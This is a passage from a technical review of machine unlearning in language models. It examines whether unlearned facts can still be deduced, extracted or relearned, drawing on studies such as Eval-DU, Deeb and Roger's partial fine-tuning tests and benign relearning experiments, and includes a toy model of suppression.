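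Recall is the share of a minimal set that the model has lost, measured on the set the method covered best. If the model lost only the target and the mother fact, recall would be two thirds, and the target would still follow from the remaining two facts. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model keeps. The table gives average accuracy once recall has reached 0.8. *Who's Harry Potter*, in the last column, compares the model's predictions with those of a copy overfitted to the target and lowers the probability of tokens that are more likely under the copy.

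| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion weights | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5, 1.3 billion | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Even at the best result, 0.77, removing one fact means losing roughly 160 of the 700. Gradient ascent could make a model fail the target question without significant damage when that was the only goal. The damage comes from removing the supporting facts, since deep removal of one fact can require the loss of more than ten.

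The threshold of 0.8 also makes the methods look better than they are. Blocking the deduction requires removing every fact in at least one minimal set, so a recall below 1 means that the target still follows from the remaining facts. Wu and colleagues find minimal sets with a randomized search that may miss some, so the measured recall can be slightly too low, but 0.8 is still far from proof of deep removal.

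High recall may not show that unlearning spreads along the logical connections between facts. At a recall of 0.8, gradient ascent left the two Llama models with over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relations. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the family relations being closer to the targets. The question format probably contributes too. Questions about family relations share a wording, such as "Who is Richard Perry to Reid Perry?", and have only eleven possible answers, so lowering the probability of "Father" after one question is likely to lower it after others. Recall is also calculated on whichever minimal set was unlearned most completely, and the search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts. Widespread loss of family relations could therefore produce a high recall by itself.

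The benchmark does not test the reversal curse, because both people's names appear in the question and the model never has to produce one from the other. Wu and colleagues also check each fact with a single question, so the model may still recall a fact they count as lost if the question is worded differently.

Eval-DU shows that unlearning a fact can leave behind other facts that imply it, but this result is compatible with unlearning reaching as far as learning does. The models learned all 700 facts by training on them directly and never had to deduce any. Training on one fact usually does not teach a model what follows from it, so we shouldn't expect unlearning a fact to remove the facts that imply it.

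Real facts often support one another less strictly than family relations do. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) represents the facts around a target as a knowledge graph with a confidence score for each, and uses powerful language models to judge whether the target can still be inferred. This method can detect when the remaining facts make a target likely, even if no fixed rule implies it. However, a judge that learned the target in its own training could wrongly rate it as inferable, so invented facts remain useful as a check.

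### Up and down a hierarchy

Luo and colleagues also ask whether a change to a broad concept spreads to narrower ones. They sort questions into root, intermediate and leaf levels, and conclude that editing spreads too far and unlearning does not spread far enough. But in their DNA example, the levels are different kinds of question around one fact. The root question is "When was the DNA double helix discovered?", and a leaf question asks about its influence on genetics research. A model could forget the date without forgetting the influence, so it is unclear how far a change should spread.

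Part of the asymmetry comes from how they measure it. They use one minus the accuracy on multi-step questions after editing as a proxy for spreading too far, and the accuracy itself after unlearning as a proxy for spreading too little. If editing and unlearning each left a model with 40% accuracy on these questions, editing would score 60% for spreading too far and unlearning 40% for spreading too little, even though the two models performed identically.

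To check whether the result depends on the method, Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with gradient ascent. They report that removal at the root still has stronger effects downwards and that leaf removals have weaker effects upwards. Neither claim can be checked from their table, which gives one accuracy per level but not how removal at one level changed accuracy at another. With 10,000 training examples, the accuracies were as follows.

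| Subject | Root | Intermediate | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 16.67% | 29.17% | 25.00% |
| Economics | 37.50% | 20.83% | 25.00% |
| Physics | 8.33% | 16.67% | 12.50% |
| History | 0.00% | 12.50% | 0.00% |
| Average | 15.6% | 19.8% | 15.6% |

The averages for root and leaf are the same. Across all five sizes of training data, 8 of the table's 20 rows have identical values at all three levels. Seven of those come from runs with one or ten examples, where gradient ascent had probably changed almost nothing.

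Every value is also a multiple of 1/24, which suggests tests of 24 questions. Guessing among four options would give 25% on average, with a standard deviation of about 9 points, and 56 of the 60 values lie within two standard deviations of that average. The four exceptions are all in history, at the two largest sizes. It is also unclear what a low score means, because after a single training example the models scored between 17% and 29% on questions about very well-known facts. The scoring may therefore count the replacement answers as correct. The table gives no real support to the claimed asymmetry.

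In another test in the same paper, GPT-4o judged open-ended answers and found too little forgetting in 35% of cases after unlearning and 20% after editing. It found that changes spread too far in 15% of cases after unlearning and 35% after editing. This supports Luo and colleagues' conclusion without relying on their proxies. But when they unlearned five facts one after another, accuracy on the first fell from 54.2% to 27.2%. For edits, it fell only from 55.0% to 53.5%. They explain that removal often affects connected knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that unlearning spreads too little.

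### Deductions in writing

A model can sometimes recover a removed fact by writing out other facts that imply it, even if it did not draw the implication during training. Suppose a model has lost "Camila's child is Wyatt" and cannot combine the two facts about Xavier internally. It cannot answer a direct question, but if it recalls both facts and writes them out, it only has to combine statements it can read. Models reverse or combine statements in the prompt far better than statements in their weights, as the comparisons of majors showed. Luo and colleagues likewise report that step-by-step reasoning may increase the knowledge that remains after unlearning.

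The reversal curse can still block some of these routes. Starting from Camila, the model can recall that her husband is Xavier. But if it learned that Xavier is Wyatt's father only from text that puts Wyatt's name first, it may be unable to get from Xavier to Wyatt. Asking "Is Wyatt Ross the child of Camila Flores?" avoids this problem because the model can recall Xavier from either name. Someone who does not know Wyatt's name could ask the same question with every name on a list of candidates.

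A model retrained without the sentence about Camila's child could make the same deduction, since it would still have learned the two supporting facts. The unlearned model therefore meets the retain-only standard. If the purpose is to keep the relationship from being disclosed, the developer must also remove at least one supporting fact. That means choosing whether to remove who Camila's husband is or who Wyatt's father is, though nobody asked for either to be removed.

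## Whether a fact that cannot be extracted is still stored

A model may fail every question about Anya Briar Forger's employer and still store the fact in its weights. This can happen because the model memorized a single biography of her and never learned to answer questions about her, or because it could answer such questions until someone applied an unlearning method to the fact.

### Three tests

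Researchers have three tests that can help to tell these models apart:

- Completion: give the model the opening of the original text and see whether it supplies the fact.
- Probing: train a simple classifier to read the fact from the model's activations, for example right after Anya's name.
- Partial fine-tuning: fine-tune the model on some of the facts and see whether it can then answer questions about the others.

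Allen-Zhu and Li's models trained on one biography per person passed the completion test but failed the other two. A classifier could not read the employer from the models' activations right after the person's name, and fine-tuning on questions about half the people did not enable the models to answer questions about the rest.

Completion and probing are weaker evidence of what a model stores once it has been unlearned. When Krishnan and colleagues unlearned facts through questions, their models could still complete many of the biographies. If the forget set had contained the biographies, the method would have trained against those completions, so a failure to complete them would be little evidence of what else the model had kept. Probes can miss information too. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that probes on models unlearned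 with RMU do not reach high accuracy, although certain prompts still extract the supposedly removed knowledge. RMU works by disturbing activations, which are what probes read.

### Fine-tuning on some of the facts

Deeb and Roger begin with a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Suppose the true answer had been 1949 and the training texts had said so. If the weights after unlearning would then be no different, apart from chance variation in training, they contain no information about the answer. Let θ be the trained weights, U the unlearning method and Y the answer. Removal is complete if

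$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where I is mutual information, which is zero when one quantity reveals nothing about the other.

Nobody can calculate how much information about a fact remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with the same design as Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments. They choose facts that can't be guessed from one another and unlearn all of them. They then fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. In both studies, the fine-tuning data leaves out the facts under test, so any rise in accuracy should come from information already in the weights.

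They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 and three sets of facts from its pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, and facts tested by questions in the MMLU and WMDP benchmarks. They unlearned plain statements of the facts, using GradDiff, RMU or training on wrong answers. They then fine-tuned the models on four-option questions about some of the facts and tested them on four-option questions about the rest. They gave the original model the same fine-tuning. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts divided by the original model's.

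The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports a case in which fine-tuning on subjects such as chemistry brought back answers about business. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after fine-tuning. However, the recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the way from chance to the original score.

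Łucki and colleagues found a similar recovery after much less training. RMU lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4% (figures as given in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

Deeb and Roger also checked their test on facts they knew were still in the model. They taught a model invented birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it was 98% accurate. They then unlearned some of the birth years by changing only the second half, so whatever the first half had stored stayed in place. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birth years and 82% on the retained ones. Partial fine-tuning raised accuracy on the unlearned ones back to 83%.

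The test can still miss stored facts, as the biography experiments show. A model that completes Anya's biography with "Meta Platforms" must hold that information in some form, so the fact doesn't count as removed under Deeb and Roger's definition. Yet partial fine-tuning did not enable the model to answer questions about it. Deeb and Roger accept that failing to recover a fact doesn't prove it was removed. For example, a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering some wouldn't help recover the rest.

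### Why one fact returns and the other does not

Training on a single biography never linked Anya's employer to her name, so fine-tuning on questions about other people teaches the model the question format but doesn't enable it to name her employer. A model that could answer the question before unlearning did have the link. If unlearning mainly suppressed the use of such links, fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts could enable the model to recall all of them again.

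A toy model shows how this could happen. It is only an illustration, and none of these studies proposes it. Give each person i a link of strength $m_i$ from their name to the right employer. Give the whole model one shared gate g, which sets how far it uses such links. The score for the right answer is

$$s_i = g\,m_i,$$

and its probability is again $1/(1+e^{-s_i})$. Before unlearning, g is 1 and every link is 4, so each right answer has a probability of 0.98.

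When gradient ascent runs on ten people at once in very small steps, each person's loss pushes the gate $g$ down in proportion to that person's link $m_i$, and pushes the link down in proportion to $g$. At the start, the gate receives ten pushes of size 4 while each link receives one push of size 1, so the gate falls 40 times as fast. The quantity $10m^2 - g^2$ stays at its initial value of 159, so when the gate reaches 0, each link has only fallen from 4 to $\sqrt{15.9}$, or about 3.99.

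| Model | Link from Anya's name | Gate | Score | Score once the gate is at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| After unlearning | 3.99 | 0 | 0 | 3.99 |
| Memorized one biography, never extractable | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Never trained on Anya | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Fine-tuning on a few of the ten people reopens the gate and brings back the others, but it has no effect on a model whose link from the name is 0. Telling the last two rows apart requires the completion test.

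Real networks need not have one gate for all such facts, and a retain set with similar questions would keep such a gate from closing. In Deeb and Roger's check, the model lost some birth years while keeping others of the same kind, and the lost ones still returned. Suppression can therefore be quite selective and still reversible.

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) looked for suppression in two-layer networks small enough for a person to read the weights. The networks learned to recognize whether an input satisfied any of several logical clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". Each clause stands in for a fact. Gradient ascent and task-vector subtraction made the networks fail on a chosen clause but barely changed the direction of the weights that encoded it.

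Kodama and colleagues then trained the networks on the other clauses only. Within 60 passes over the data, the erased clause had returned in 46% of the runs that used gradient ascent to erase it and 83% of those that used task vectors. The weights moved almost entirely along the line of the earlier erasure, which they take as evidence that further training reverses the erasure instead of disturbing it at random. But clauses that had not been erased showed nearly the same pattern, which weakens this evidence because the weights of one clause may just tend to move together.

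### Comparing with a model that never learned the fact

In the toy model, relearning a suppressed fact takes much less time than learning a new one, so unlearning does not return the model to its state before it learned the fact. Training on one person raises that person's score at a rate proportional to $m^2 + g^2$, which starts at 15.9 for a suppressed fact and at 1 for a fact the model never learned. Raising the score from 0 to 4 takes about 3.4 units of training time for the suppressed fact and 11.2 for the new one. Both models were guessing before this training, so no test of their answers would have revealed the difference.

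*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) ran this kind of comparison on TOFU with Llama-2 by fine-tuning unlearned models on the forget set itself. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training quickly regained the answers. Those unlearned with the paper's own method, DareU, resisted relearning for longer, but still not as well as a retrained model.

If an unlearned model relearns more slowly than a retrained one, that also shows that unlearning has not restored the earlier state. *UNO* (2025) briefly trained image generators further on 20 examples of the class they had unlearned. On handwritten digits, the unlearned models regained less than a third as much as a retrained model did, but on celebrity faces they regained 1.3 to 1.5 times as much.

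Giving the retrained model the same further training shows how much that training teaches by itself. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about the fictitious authors in TOFU. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, although it had never seen the facts. Feng and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in the benchmark. The set has ten questions for each author, so some of the gain may also come from overlap between questions about the same person, although Feng and colleagues say the questions are about distinct people. Either way, part of the apparent recovery on such a benchmark may be new learning.

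Deeb and Roger ran this control for their invented birth years. A model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same fine-tuning, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They could not run it for facts from pretraining, because that would require a Llama-3 trained without those facts. Instead, they chose facts that reveal little about one another.

Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, build the control into their measure. They study knowledge-graph embeddings, which are not language models but tables that hold a vector for each person or thing and rank possible facts by combining the vectors. Facts in a graph help to predict one another, so even a model retrained without the forgotten facts recovers some of them when it trains on new ones. Let M be a score for how highly a model ranks the forgotten facts, and let both models receive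 identical further training. Leakage is then

$$\big(M^{\text{after}}_{\text{unlearned}} - M^{\text{before}}_{\text{unlearned}}\big) - \big(M^{\text{after}}_{\text{retrained}} - M^{\text{before}}_{\text{retrained}}\big).$$

On a standard graph, the GraphDPO method at first ranked the forgotten facts almost as low as the retrained model did. Further training on true facts, which did not include the forgotten ones, then brought back about as much as the method had removed, even after subtracting what the retrained model recovered. Fazel and colleagues trace this to shared vectors. To forget a fact about a person, the method moves that person's vector, which also worsens its rankings of true facts about them. Further training repairs those rankings by moving the vector back, and this restores the forgotten fact.

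An unlearned model can also recover under one prompt form but not another. Feng and colleagues scored unlearned models on WMDP's biology questions in two ways after fine-tuning. The models regained the original accuracy when scored by the probabilities of the letters A to D, but not when scored by the probabilities of the answers' text. This difference was clearest for models unlearned with NPO. Recovery was also easier when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the forget set.

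Fine-tuning also changes the model, so one can object that it tests a different model than the developer released. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore kept the weights fixed and varied only the prompt. It recovered about twice as much as randomly sampling the model's answers. This measurement is more relevant for someone who can only send prompts, but anyone who can download the weights can also fine-tune them.

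### Sentence structure or topic

Training that contains none of the forgotten content can bring it back too, as Łucki and colleagues' five examples did. Researchers call this benign relearning. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark that varies how closely the later training data relate to the forgotten content, found stronger recovery when the overlap was larger.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* disputes that the topic of the training text determines how much a model relearns. BLUR's larger data sets produced more training steps. When the data sets were compared at an equal number of steps, using the best score reached at any step, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. After a model had unlearned Harry Potter facts, training on filler text like "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much of that knowledge as training on descriptions of Harry Potter.

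The study then used TOFU to compare how topic and sentence structure affect the recovery of unlearned facts. After unlearning ten authors, models were tested on questions that give an author's birthplace, such as Kuwait City, and birth date, and ask for the full name. Some models then trained on other questions about the same authors, while others trained on full-name questions about authors they were supposed to remember. When the unlearning had used 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other questions about the same authors recovered none of the names, even after many steps. Training on full-name questions about other authors brought the forgotten names back within a few steps. Those questions could not have taught the model the forgotten names, so the names must still have been in the weights.

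These two kinds of question also differ in direction. The question about Kuwait City gives a description and asks for a name, while the other questions about the same author give his name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and ask for details such as his birthplace. Because of the reversal curse, the other questions would probably have failed to restore the name however similar their wording was, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of structure from that of direction.

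Another experiment in the same paper kept the direction fixed, asking for a name from a description, but reworded the forget-set questions in several ways. After 50 steps of unlearning on these questions, training the model on the same full-name questions about other people as before brought back none of the forgotten names. Unlearning on the reworded questions also did less damage to what the model knew about the retained authors. Its answers about them had an overlap of 0.41 with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 after unlearning on the original questions.

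The paper explains both results by arguing that unlearning on uniform questions suppresses the answer template more than the names. Questions with the same structure restore the template, and the model then produces the names again. In the toy model, the template would be the gate. The gradients support this explanation. At the unlearned weights, full-name questions about other authors gave nearly the same gradient direction as the forgotten questions. Varied questions share less phrasing, so gradient ascent has to act on the names.

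### What unlearning removes first

If unlearning begins by suppressing surface phrasing, a partly unlearned model should no longer recite a text but still know what it says. Cheng and Amiri's results on MUSE fit this pattern, which they call "first suppress, then unlearn". They tested models along the straight line from the original weights to the unlearned weights, and the models could still answer questions about the text after they could no longer recite it. For much of the line the models behaved like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only near certain points.

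The intermediate model can answer questions about a text that it no longer reproduces, whereas a model that has memorized a single biography can reproduce the text but can't answer questions about it.

However, the order in which prompt forms stop working probably depends on the forget set. MUSE draws its forget sets from news articles and books, so unlearning acts directly on the model's ability to recite them. When Krishnan and colleagues unlearned on questions, the answers disappeared but many completions survived. Both results fit the simpler rule that unlearning first blocks the prompt forms most similar to the forget set.

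Cheng and Amiri also tested models whose weights lie on the straight line between those of an unlearned model and a retrained one. If the two models work in similar ways internally, performance should change smoothly along that line. On measures of forgetting, most methods failed this test even when their models were about as useful as the retrained one, and only NPO showed a clear similarity to retraining. This evidence is indirect, but like the relearning results, it suggests that a model can answer as if it had forgotten a fact without being in the state that retraining would produce.

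### When facts do not return

Deeb and Roger's test did not recover all the unlearned facts. They fine-tuned Llama-3 on invented birth years, trained it to unlearn them, and repeated the partial fine-tuning. The recovery rate was high after RMU but below 35% after GradDiff and after training on wrong answers. If the original model answered nearly all the questions correctly, a rate below 35% is close to what a model that had never seen the birth years would score.

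*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* suggests that unlearning can reverse fine-tuning fairly easily. If so, learning and unlearning are more likely to be symmetric for facts added by fine-tuning than for facts from pretraining, and benchmarks built on invented facts would make unlearning look more durable than it is. A fact's origin cannot be the only factor, though, because *Rethinking Benign Relearning* recovered some of TOFU's facts, which also come from fine-tuning.

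Distillation was the exception among Kodama and colleagues' methods. It trains a new network to imitate the old one, using only data that do not involve the clause to be forgotten. The new network's weights barely resembled the original encoding of that clause, and training on the other clauses never restored it. Training on all the clauses, including the missing one, did not restore it within 60 passes either, probably because the new network had already organized its weights around the remaining clauses. Training on the missing clause alone restored it in 17 passes, compared with 7 after gradient ascent. These networks have two layers, and Kodama and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

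Distillation builds a network that never trained on the clause, so it is closer to retraining than to reversing the original training. The low recovery of the birth years is harder to interpret, because GradDiff started from a model that had learned them. Deeb and Roger could teach the missing birth years to the unlearned model and to the model that never saw them, then compare how long each takes. Equal times would be stronger evidence of removal than a low recovery rate, because recovery can also be low when a model still stores a fact in a form that questions don't retrieve.
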